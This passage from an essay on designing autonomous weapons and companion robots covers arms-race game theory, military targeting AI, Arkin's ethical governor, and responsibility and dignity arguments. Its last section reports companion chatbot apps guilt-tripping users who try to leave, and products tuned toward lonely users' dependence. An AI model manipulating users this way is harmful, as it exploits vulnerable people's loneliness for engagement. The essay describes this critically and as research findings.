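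The numbers are invented, and real states have more than two options and more than one rival. But the tables help identify the facts that matter, starting with how much a state gains from being the only one with the weapon. If autonomous drones would win it a war, the prisoner's dilemma is the better description. If a rival could copy them within months, the advantage would soon disappear, and both states would be left with weapons that might misfire, start a war by accident or reach terrorists. The signatories of the 2015 open letter feared an arms race because the weapons would be cheap, but that is also a reason to think a lone builder's lead would be short.

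The choice also depends on how much a state loses by waiting. Suppose a state that abstained alone in the stag hunt could catch up quickly, and so got 1.8 instead of 1. Abstaining would then be the better choice as long as the chance of the rival abstaining was more than about 17 per cent. A state that already has good drones and needs only to change their software might be in roughly this position.

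Restraint also depends on whether states can see what their rivals are doing. If the prisoner's dilemma repeats every year, a state tempted to build has to consider how its rival will respond. Suppose each state values next year's payoff at a fraction d of this year's, and each will build permanently once it catches the other building. Lasting restraint is worth 3/(1 − d). Cheating brings 4 for one year and 2 in every later year, for a total value of 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good if d is at least one half. If it takes two years to discover the cheating, the cheat gets 4 in both years, and d has to be at least 0.71. Secret programmes therefore make restraint harder even for fairly patient governments. Autonomy is easy to hide, because a drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

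### Software that recommends targets

Much of the military AI now in use recommends targets to people but does not carry out attacks. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. According to CSIS, it now combines information from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through chatbots. It also analyses live video and helps units tell friend from foe. Russia is hurrying to build an equivalent called Svod. In March 2026, the US deputy defense secretary made Maven a formal programme with its own place in the budget.

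Israel's best-known AI targeting system is Lavender, which recommended people in Gaza as targets. Drone Wars UK says such systems contributed to the very high civilian death toll there. Britain's defence review set aside £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors with weapons. Drone Wars UK has listed 26 British military AI programmes, including Project Asgard, which is meant to help the army find and strike targets. The group says the defence ministry refused to give details of three others in the air force.

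None of these is a lethal autonomous weapon so long as a person approves each attack, but that approval may be a weak check. Drone Wars UK warns that Britain's targeting web could leave soldiers with minutes, or at worst seconds, to decide whether a drone should kill. If an officer approves nearly everything on the list without time to check it, the software has in effect chosen the targets. But a weapon that attacks without approval gives nobody the chance to refuse, whereas an officer who must approve attacks can be given more time and better information.

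### Weapons that select and attack

Israel has made a weapon of this kind since the 1990s. The Harpy is a small drone that circles over an area until it detects a hostile radar, then dives into it without an operator approving the attack. It needs no modern AI because it can find a radar by the signal it emits. Israel sold Harpies to China in the 1990s, so at least one major army got such a weapon without asking its own engineers to invent it. The Harpy targets equipment rather than people, though it may well kill the radar's crew.

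Evidence about more recent weapons is harder to interpret. In 2021 a panel of UN experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed anyone on its own. The manufacturer said an operator has to select the target.

The strongest recent candidate is Russia's V2U drone, but the evidence is mixed. CSIS says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia has come closest, but it also says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements can be true if "end-to-end" means that the drone does everything itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike. A drone that does less could still be a lethal autonomous weapon if it chose and attacked its target without approval. Ukrainian military intelligence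 said in 2025 that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself. However, Ukraine is not a neutral source on Russian weapons, and a drone with this ability may not use it on every flight.

Ukraine's own drones routinely use AI to recognise targets and help with navigation, but in the typical mission that CSIS describes, a human commander decides whether to attack. The raid on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, for which Ukraine hid drones in lorries, is an intermediate case. Ukraine's security service said that some drones lost their signal and completed the attack under AI control, following a route planned in advance to targets that people had already chosen.

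A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, says drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in this war, and CSIS says they carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. Human pilots flew most of those drones, so the figures don't measure autonomy. They do show why every army wants drones, and how many machines could become autonomous if the software improved and the rules changed.

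China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and four-legged robots at its military parade in Beijing in September 2025. The machines clearly exist, but a parade can't show how autonomous they would be in combat or who would approve their attacks.

The British government has set aside £300 million to start work on Storm Fighter, an uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside crewed fighters, and £220 million for Project NYX, which would provide robotic companions for Apache helicopters, according to Axios' *British robo-wingmen are "very much today's business"*. Storm Fire would be a long-range strike drone. A Storm Fighter demonstrator should fly by "at least 2030". The minister responsible called it a "guardian angel" and "attack dog", but these descriptions give little indication of whether a human would have to approve each shot.

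### American policy in 2026

The revised American targeting doctrine forecasts complete autonomy, but it also says that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas." It calls for clear ethical guidelines without supplying any. It warns against depending on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use.

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The Phalanx has selected and shot at missiles for decades, so the statement is true only if the official did not count it as AI. The statement still implies that the Pentagon was not using AI to attack without human approval in June 2026, when Bloomberg published its report. A month later Tan wrote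 that nobody had reported the United States deploying an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and that a natural reading of Pentagon policy was that it had not authorised one. He also mentioned Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis that might eventually count as such weapons.

American policy would permit such a weapon if it passed the required reviews. A person has to decide to deploy it, but it "can then operate autonomously", according to the Congressional Research Service's (2026) March note on the Anthropic dispute.

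The June order gave the Pentagon 90 days to update that policy, Directive 3000.09. Gallego (2026), a letter from the Arizona senator Ruben Gallego to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warned that a rapid revision could endanger American troops and their allies, and asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Tan wanted the new version to settle cases such as one in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the policy allowed the swarm to hunt them down one by one, the machines would have considerably more freedom than the commander had when choosing the formation.

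The 90 days ran out on 3 September. By early December there was no sign of a public update, and the latest known version was still the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon may have met the deadline without publishing the new text. The law requires it to tell the defence committees in Congress about a change within 30 days, which it could do without making the text public.

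The Pentagon has moved faster on organisation. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to spread drones and robots across the armed forces. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had asked for $74 billion for drone and counter-drone technology. CSIS reports that the group already responsible for autonomous warfare began in late 2025 with $225 million and that its next budget request was about $54 billion, roughly 240 times as much. Congress decides how much of these requests to grant, and much of the money would go on drones with human operators.

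Hegseth chose Elon Musk as one of three leaders of a related study on the future of warfare. Musk had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Leading a study doesn't clearly break the pledge, but his appointment suggests that the Pentagon doesn't expect it to be much of an obstacle.

The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that requires the Pentagon to propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. She reports that setting it up requires legislation. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), says the president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress afterwards, though its special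 budget and purchasing powers may need a new law. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten said their teams had found risks in using the systems in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at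 an early stage. Still, if the systems are dangerous to the army that uses them, building them is worth less than the prisoner's dilemma assumes.

### Predictions that help to come true

People who say that autonomous weapons are inevitable may help to make them so. In the stag hunt, a government that puts the chance of its rival abstaining at 60 per cent should abstain. If its advisers convince it that the true figure is 40 per cent, it should build. The rival sees the new programme, becomes more pessimistic and builds as well. Each government's decision to build then seems to confirm what the other's advisers predicted, and both governments get a payoff of 2 instead of the 4 they would have got if both had abstained.

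Official documents contain a lot of this reasoning. The White House justified its June order partly by saying that competitors were deploying autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and the officers who revised the targeting doctrine cited adversaries' advances in AI. A Chinese planner could use the same two documents to argue that China cannot wait. Outside government, experts at CSIS tell American readers that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from every engagement.

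This reply has limits. In a prisoner's dilemma, building is the better choice whatever a state believes about its rival, so a more hopeful forecast would not change the decision. A Ukrainian unit whose drones keep losing their signal would have a reason to want autonomy even if Russia gave up the V2U. A warning about a rival may also be accurate, and ignoring it could then be disastrous. The reply is strongest for countries at peace, such as the United States and China, where fear of a rival's future weapons accounts for more of the demand.

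It is too late to prevent every autonomous weapon, since the Phalanx and the Harpy have existed for decades, but it doesn't follow that every large army will have swarms that hunt people without supervision. States have given up some weapons they knew how to build, including lasers designed to blind soldiers. Britain's Storm Fighter has yet to fly and America's new command has yet to open, so their governments can still decide how much the machines will do without a human's approval.

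## Whether it is wrong to build an artificial soldier

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that robots that kill could save civilian lives. He has spent years designing software for such robots, and he also knows the world that produced AIBO, having held a visiting post at a Sony laboratory in Tokyo in 2005. His position differs from that of people who forecast that designers will refuse and people who reply that armies will find somebody else, who mostly agree that refusing is the decent thing to do.

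### Machines without fear or anger

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin expects robots to obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. Those laws forbid attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, as well as attacks that would do civilians more harm than the military gain can justify. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* defends the same test, under which a machine has to do better than the average human soldier.

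A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding toward him may shoot because he fears a bomb. A robot could wait until it was sure, because an army can replace a robot. It also would not shoot to avenge dead friends. Arkin also thinks machines could avoid bending new information to fit what they already expect, as people do under stress. He believes this mistake contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computer had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes, and its presence might discourage soldiers from committing them.

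Arkin cites a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on American troops in Iraq to show how much soldiers' conduct could improve. About 10 per cent of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17 per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Very angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat people as those with little anger, which fits Arkin's theory. But "mistreatment" in this survey meant needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking somebody. An armed drone would not replace the soldier who kicks a man during a house search, so the figures are weak evidence of how many wrongful killings it would prevent.

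Emotion is also only one cause of atrocities. Arkin's own list of reasons why armies kill civilians includes ethnic cleansing, punishing a population and military advantage. He points out that AI systems do not think in these ways, but governments sometimes do, and a machine ordered to empty a village would feel no reluctance. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American troops and the villagers they were killing, and told his crew to fire on the troops if they went on. A robot without anger would presumably also lack whatever moved Thompson. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that official authorisation and routine already make it easier for people to kill, and that autonomous weapons would strengthen both effects on the people who use them.

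### The ethical governor

Arkin's answer to the problem of unlawful orders is to build the law into the machine. His laboratory designed an "ethical governor", named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast, and tested a prototype in simulation in 2009. It works as follows:

1. The robot's main software finds a target and proposes an attack. The governor intercepts the command before it reaches the weapons.
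2. The governor turns information from sensors, maps and orders into simple statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a hospital. The sensors also supply a degree of certainty that the target is a combatant, and this has to reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. It checks every active prohibition. Some come from the laws of war and others from the rules for the particular mission. If even one applies, the robot may not fire.
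4. It looks for an obligation, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. If nothing in its orders requires the attack, the robot holds its fire.
5. It compares the available weapons and the points from which it could release them, and estimates the deaths and damage each would cause. It chooses the least harmful option that would still destroy the target, and rejects the attack if even that would do too much harm for a target of this importance.
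6. If the attack passes every check, the weapon fires. Otherwise the governor blocks it and tells the operator why.

Let c be the robot's certainty about the target, t the minimum certainty required, H the expected civilian harm from the best available option, and L(m) the most harm allowed for a target of military importance m. The robot may attack only if c ≥ t, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and H ≤ L(m).

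In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral inside its permitted zone. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural site and blocked the attack. In another, the drone found a convoy with a hospital to the west, a block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The governor found a spot where a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings and allowed the attack, although the blast might have killed anyone in the taxi.

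The taxi example shows how much the governor's decisions depend on L(m). Arkin's team rated military importance from 1 to 5. At level 2, which they gave the convoy, the governor allowed only low civilian harm. At level 5, it allowed even high harm. The team invented these values for the demonstration, but an army would have to choose real ones. The governor would enforce callous values as reliably as humane ones. The design requires two people's permission to change the encoded laws of war, which would hinder a rogue officer but not a government that wanted the changes.

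Whether any army will use the governor is unclear. Arkin told Hyman, a technology writer, that he had received little or no feedback from the Pentagon after handing over his work. But the Pentagon has kept funding such research, and its research agency, DARPA, paid for a later project by Arkin, Wagner and other engineers from Georgia Tech, Penn State and the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Their paper, *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, proposes a score for a weapon's legal and ethical readiness. A zero means the proposed use is illegal, a one means it barely meets the law, and higher numbers mean it does better. The scheme is still under development, and its main example is the same convoy, hospital and taxi.

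### Telling fighters from civilians

In the simulations, the governor received correct information about who the soldiers were. A real drone over a cemetery would have to distinguish fighters burying a comrade from villagers burying a neighbour. Arkin lists this among the "daunting problems remaining" and says it is too early to tell whether his project will succeed.

Uniforms help identify combatants, but many fighters don't wear them, and a farmer may carry a rifle to guard his sheep. A soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago may now be trying to surrender, perhaps able to raise only one arm. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants because they can't understand subtle signs of people's intentions. This is a campaign group's judgement, made without test results,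 but companies that sell AI have expressed similar doubts, including Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

Public test results are scarce and mostly concern easier tasks. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers recognised tanks with 84 per cent accuracy, and the American targeting software Maven with about 60 per cent. Image recognition has improved since, so the gap may have narrowed or closed. But fighters are much harder to distinguish from farmers by sight than tanks are from tractors. The best-known figure for identifying people comes from Israeli intelligence officers, who told journalists in 2024 that about one in ten of a sample of Lavender's recommendations had been found to be mistaken. Lavender worked from records such as phone data, so this figure does not measure how well a drone could identify people through a camera. It also excludes relatives who died because they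 were at home with someone Lavender had identified correctly.

Even accurate software can mark mostly civilians for attack when fighters are rare. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, of whom 200 are fighters, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. It will flag 190 fighters and 490 civilians, so 72 per cent of the people it marks will be civilians. To get that share down to 10 per cent, it could misidentify only about one civilian in 460. In a trench with 980 soldiers and 20 civilians, the same software would flag 931 soldiers and one civilian. A weapon that used it might therefore be tolerable at the front but deeply wrong in a town. The problem would rarely arise with a weapon that attacked only warships far out at sea.

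Philosophers call such objections contingent because they depend on faults that engineers might fix. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), an account of work by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, says that many of the usual objections to autonomous weapons are contingent. If machines came to distinguish fighters from civilians better than soldiers do, the objection would become a reason to build them, because an army that kept using soldiers would kill civilians it could have spared. Nobody has shown that machines can do this yet, so for now Arkin's argument justifies research and testing much better than it justifies deployment.

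### Protecting one's own side

Strawser, who teaches philosophy at the US Naval Postgraduate School, bases a different argument for uncrewed weapons on his "principle of unnecessary risk" (quoted in Olsthoorn's *Killing from a Safe Distance*, 2022). Roughly, a commander who orders somebody to achieve a good goal must not expose them to deadly risk unless the risk helps to achieve it, and must choose means that respect justice and don't make the world worse. Strawser concluded that an army fighting for a just cause has a duty to use remotely piloted drones where they work as well as crewed aircraft. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) builds on the principle to defend autonomous weapons too.

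Strawser's principle, however, supports autonomy only when remote control is impossible and the alternative is to send people. A pilot who flies a drone from Nevada is already out of danger, so letting the drone choose its own targets makes her no safer. But if jamming has cut the link to every drone near an enemy trench, a commander may have to choose between sending twenty soldiers and sending a drone that picks its own targets. The principle then favours the drone, provided that it would not kill more civilians than the soldiers would.

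As Olsthoorn explains, the political philosopher Michael Walzer thinks soldiers must accept some danger to themselves to reduce the danger to civilians. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO lost nobody to enemy action, while about 500 civilians died, and its bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower. But Olsthoorn points out that drones may remove this trade-off. A drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft, so it may protect both the pilot and the people below. Giving up drones would then endanger both just to prove the soldiers' courage. He also notes that states have used drones in places such as Pakistan and Yemen where they might not have sent aircraft at all, and that even a careful attack kills more civilians than no attack.

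Self-defence gives designers a more direct reason to build. If a country is invaded, its people may use force to stop the invader, and somebody has to make the weapons. An engineer who refuses may leave her neighbours to be killed. This argument requires only that robots be good enough to use lawfully, not that they be gentler than soldiers, and it is probably the best reason a decent person could have for building one. It is strongest for a machine like the Phalanx, whose targets are unmanned. But the right of self-defence covers only necessary and proportionate force, and some weapons, such as poison gas, are forbidden even to an invaded country.

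### Who would be to blame

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine understood the situation and had a reason for what it did, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too costly. If a human pilot had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow, a philosopher in Australia, asks whom a court should try, and argues as follows:

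1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes. To kill people without this is to treat them like vermin.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for the bombing. They may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people, and a machine that learns from experience may do things they could neither predict nor control. Parents are not to blame for what their children do after leaving home.
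3. The commander cannot fairly answer for it either, because the machine chose the target and his orders did not determine its choice.
4. The machine cannot answer for it, because holding someone responsible means being able to punish them, and nobody can punish a thing that doesn't suffer.
5. So nobody can fairly answer for these deaths, and the army may not use the weapon.

Sparrow illustrates this responsibility gap by comparing the machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape an adult's control but too immature to take the blame. Building a machine that could suffer would close the gap, but the machine would then be a moral person. Its death in battle would matter as much as a human soldier's, so the army would lose its reason for using robots.

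Sparrow's argument is narrower than people often suppose. It applies only to machines that form and revise their own aims, and nobody has shown that any army has one. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day resembled long-range artillery, whose shells may land in the wrong place, so the officer who ordered their use remained responsible. The radar-hunting Harpy seems to belong with these weapons.

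Critics usually attack the third premise. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) turn the comparison with child soldiers against Sparrow. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, abducted children and made them fight. Its leader, Joseph Kony, did not control every shot they fired, but he is plainly responsible for their killings because he armed them knowing what was likely to happen. Likewise, a general who sends out a machine that is not competent to choose targets is responsible for what it does.

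That reply is convincing when the general has been reckless, but the case is harder when he has been careful. Simpson and Müller compare it to a bridge that engineers have built to withstand every reasonably likely flood. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge and people die, nobody is to blame. Weapons could have a similar "tolerance level". Suppose regulators allow one wrongful attack in a thousand, and an army makes 20,000 attacks with a machine that meets the standard. About 20 attacks will be wrongful, even though everyone did their job properly. Simpson and Müller accept this, as long as using the weapon distributes the risks of war fairly. But people who drive over a bridge also benefit from it, whereas a villager under a drone may get nothing in return for the risk.

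Others try to make sure that somebody is always responsible for what the machine does. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a high-ranking person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever it does. This would answer Sparrow's complaint that it is unfair to punish an officer for something he didn't control, since the officer would have agreed to it. It does less for the victims' families, who would see a volunteer punished for a decision he didn't make. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, divides responsibility among the people in the chain of command. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* instead challenges the fourth premise, that no one could punish a machine.

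Better machines would kill fewer surrendering soldiers, but if Sparrow is right, nobody would be responsible for the remaining deaths. Even if his argument does not show that every autonomous weapon is wrong, it gives designers a reason to keep a weapon's behaviour predictable and to record who authorised what.

### Dignity and the right reasons

Some critics would object to an artificial soldier even if it never made a mistake. Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that individuals and states have a duty not to let a machine initiate lethal force on its own. His argument is partly legal. Judging whether an attack is necessary and whether its harm to civilians is excessive means weighing things that have no common measure, and he thinks the laws of war implicitly require a human to do this. Human Rights Watch adds that these weapons would reduce people to data points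 and kill them without understanding what a life is worth.

*Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, quotes an even stronger statement by Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings. He called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force an "affront to human dignity". He was writing about law enforcement, though. A police officer may shoot only to stop a serious threat, and owes each suspect an individual judgement of what he is doing. In war, soldiers may usually shoot enemy soldiers because of the side they are on, without judging them individually.

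Accepted weapons treat people no better than autonomous ones, which is a difficulty for the dignity argument. A gunner firing at coordinates 20 kilometres away never sees the people he kills, let alone reflects on the value of their lives. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it matters whether a human or a machine kills a soldier. Sparrow claims in *Robots and Respect* that using autonomous weapons fails to show enemy soldiers the respect that using other weapons can. A 2016 reply, also titled *Robots and Respect*, calls this difference illusory.

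Dignity also may not outweigh survival. Suppose a villager has a one in 100 chance of being killed by mistake if human soldiers attack the fighters nearby, and a one in 200 chance if robots do. Most people would surely choose the robots for their own village. A defender of dignity can reply that people sometimes consent to degrading treatment, but it would be odd to protect the villager's dignity by doubling her risk of death.

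Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think the wrong lies in the machine's motives. They first argue that moral judgement can't be reduced to a list of rules, so no program could fully contain it. This challenges Arkin's governor, which works by checking rules. They then argue that a machine which always reached the right answer would still not act for the right reasons, because it would not act for reasons at all. They compare it to a sociopath who joins the army and kills only lawful targets, but cannot care why they are lawful. Many people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers on purpose, however well they behaved.

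Strawser is thus a main source for both the duty to use drones and an objection to letting them decide. The positions are compatible because he and his co-authors describe the lack of right reasons as one consideration that others can outweigh. If robots killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do, using them could still be right. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both their argument and Sparrow's as relying on an incoherent picture of the machine. If the machine really makes decisions, it is hard to see why it shouldn't be responsible for them. If it doesn't, the reasons that matter are those of the people who built and sent it, and these may be good.

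### The objection to designing weapons at all

The Australian philosopher John Forge thinks it is wrong to design any weapon, autonomous or not. A weapon's purpose is to harm people or destroy things, and even a deterrent works only because it can cause harm. The designer gives others the means to do that harm. Designs can also outlast the war that seemed to justify them and reach people the designer would never have chosen to arm. Mikhail Kalashnikov said he had designed his rifle to defend the Soviet Union, but copies of it later armed militias and child soldiers on several continents.

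Making the machine more reliable would not answer Forge's argument. An artificial soldier that hits exactly the people its owner wants dead is more useful to a government that wants to kill its opponents, and such a government could remove Arkin's governor. Software makes the problem worse in one respect, because copying a program costs almost nothing, while each rifle has to be manufactured.

The best reply is that if all conscientious designers followed Forge, the invaded country's defenders would have to rely on old weapons and on whatever less conscientious people were willing to make. His rule would also forbid the Phalanx, even though that gun has a narrow use and would make a poor tool of repression. It seems more reasonable to compare the harm a particular design is likely to do over its whole life, including in the wrong hands, with the harm it is likely to prevent. A designer can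 rarely calculate this, but she can tell that a gun for shooting down missiles is a better choice than a cheap drone that hunts people by their appearance.

Unlike Kalashnikov, software designers can make a weapon work only in certain places, stop working after a certain date, or need a code that they can withhold. This would partly address Forge's concern about lasting harm. But armies do not want to depend on a supplier's permission during a war, and the White House's June 2026 order was meant to prevent such dependence for American forces. A designer who accepts those terms has little more control over what happens to the weapon afterward than Kalashnikov did.

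## Whether a companion is the innocent thing to build

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for killings by an autonomous weapon. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), he had already called it misguided and unethical to give lonely old people robots for company, though he admitted that this was far from the most urgent problem in the world. If he is right, a designer who turns down weapons work to build companions may still wrong the people who use them. She might also wrong the companions, if a made being could ever have interests of its own.

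### A dog that cannot love its owner

Sparrow was writing about AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Sony advertised it as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts", and people had bought about 90,000. AIBO had six programmed "emotions", which it displayed by wagging its tail or changing the colour of its eyes. Its designers timed its reactions to make it seem sentient. It responded at once to a loud noise, but paused before responding to some other things, as if it were thinking.

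Sparrow argues that a real dog is good company partly because it has experiences of its own. It can be glad that its owner is home, and because it needs her, she feels wanted. A robot dog has no experiences to share. Sparrow thinks a person could love it as she would love a real dog only if she believed, at some level, that it loved her back. That belief is false, and he thinks people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world as it is.

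Sparrow considers the owner foolish rather than wicked, and reserves his moral criticism for the designer. A designer who intends people to become attached to a robot through a false belief is encouraging them to deceive themselves. Selling the robot may be wrong even if the designer foresees the attachment without intending it. Sparrow compares robot pets to a virtual-reality machine that would convince bedridden grandparents that they were dancing at balls and skiing. He says few people would think this an acceptable way to treat them, even if the grandparents came to prefer it.

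The obvious reply is that owners know their companion is a machine. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) quotes people who want a robot dog because it is not a real one. One lost a dog and can't face losing another, and a second likes the idea of a pet that "doesn't need exercise, and doesn't die in a dozen years".

Sparrow anticipated this reply. He says that an owner who knows her dog is a robot and still loves it as she would a living pet must subconsciously hold a mistaken belief. That is hard to test, since nothing she says about her beliefs would count against it. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, draws a more plausible explanation from the old puzzle of why people have feelings about fictional characters. A reader can cry over Anna Karenina without believing, even subconsciously, that she existed, and an AIBO owner may love her robot in much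 the same way.

The comparison with fiction works less well for people with dementia, who may take Paro, the robotic seal, for a living animal. It is also weaker for chatbots, because a chatbot can message its user to say it has missed her, and a novel can't. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) are concerned with deception that does harm, for instance when a robot's lifelike behaviour leads people to trust it with the care of somebody vulnerable. This is a better test than Sparrow's, because it depends on what happens to the people who use these machines.

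### Trials of robot pets

Researchers in the United States compared AIBO with a living dog. They divided 38 nursing-home residents into three groups, which received regular visits from a dog, from AIBO or from neither. After about two months, residents in both visited groups were less lonely than those in the third. The researchers found no significant difference between the dog and the robot, but with only about a dozen people in each group, they could easily have missed one.

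A much larger Australian trial involved 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes. For ten weeks, some residents spent 15 minutes with Paro three times a week, some spent the same time with a Paro whose robotic features were switched off, and the rest had their usual care. Residents with the working robot looked at it and talked to it more than those with the switched-off one did. The working robot also improved mood and reduced agitation on some measures compared with usual care, but not compared with the switched-off seal.

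The Australian result weakens Sparrow's claim that the most important benefits depend on mistaking the robot for an animal, because some of the comfort seems to come from holding something soft. It also weakens the case for the robot, since a plush toy is cheaper. Neither trial can refute Sparrow completely, because he concedes that a robot might produce all the feelings a real pet does, but denies that those feelings are worth having when directed at a machine. Many people would think it harsh to say this to a frightened woman who calms down when she strokes a toy seal.

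### Trials of chatbots

The evidence that companion chatbots help comes mostly from short studies. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found that a session with a chatbot reduced people's loneliness about as much as a conversation with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another study by the group, people who used a companion every day for a week felt less lonely after using it. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the effect.

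In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI published a longer trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, one for each combination of three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or anything the user liked). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

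By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised less. In every group, people who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Voice seemed to help at first compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended ones, but less dependent on the chatbot.

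The finding about heavy users doesn't prove that chatbots make people lonely, though news reports often treated it as proof. The researchers assigned the voice and the topics but let participants decide how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer. Everyone in the trial also used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the average participant would have become slightly less lonely without it.

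Hannah Rose Kirk and her colleagues came closer to testing whether designing for attachment does harm. In trials with 3,532 people, published in December 2025, they varied how strongly a model behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment. People kept wanting to use them, but after a month the researchers found no benefit to users' psychological or social health.

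In a 2026 trial, psychologists at the University of British Columbia had first-term students exchange daily messages for two weeks with either a randomly chosen fellow student or a very supportive chatbot, while others kept a short journal. Messaging a fellow student reduced loneliness, but messaging the chatbot did no better than keeping the journal. This supports Sparrow's complaint that robots distract from better remedies, since a university can introduce two lonely students to each other at almost no cost. The result is less relevant to someone who is housebound or wants to talk at three in the morning.

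These trials give little reason to think that using a chatbot for a few weeks harms the average user or relieves loneliness for longer than an evening. But averages can hide serious harm to a few people. When OpenAI analysed millions of ChatGPT conversations alongside the trial, a small group of users accounted for a large share of the emotional conversations.

### How dependence can arise without anyone wanting it

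A company can make users dependent on its companion without anyone there intending to. Suppose it tests a new version on 100 people who each use the old one for 20 minutes a day. With the new version, 95 of them keep to 20 minutes, while five lonely people increase their use to an hour. The average rises from 20 minutes to 22. The managers see a 10 per cent improvement and release the new version, although the whole increase comes from five people who may be getting worse. If they repeat this process every month, they may end up with a product that is very good at keeping lonely people using it.

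De Freitas and his colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the app responded manipulatively, for instance by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something she would miss. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. They kept talking more out of curiosity and anger than enjoyment. One of the six apps never used these tactics, so a companion can be built without them.

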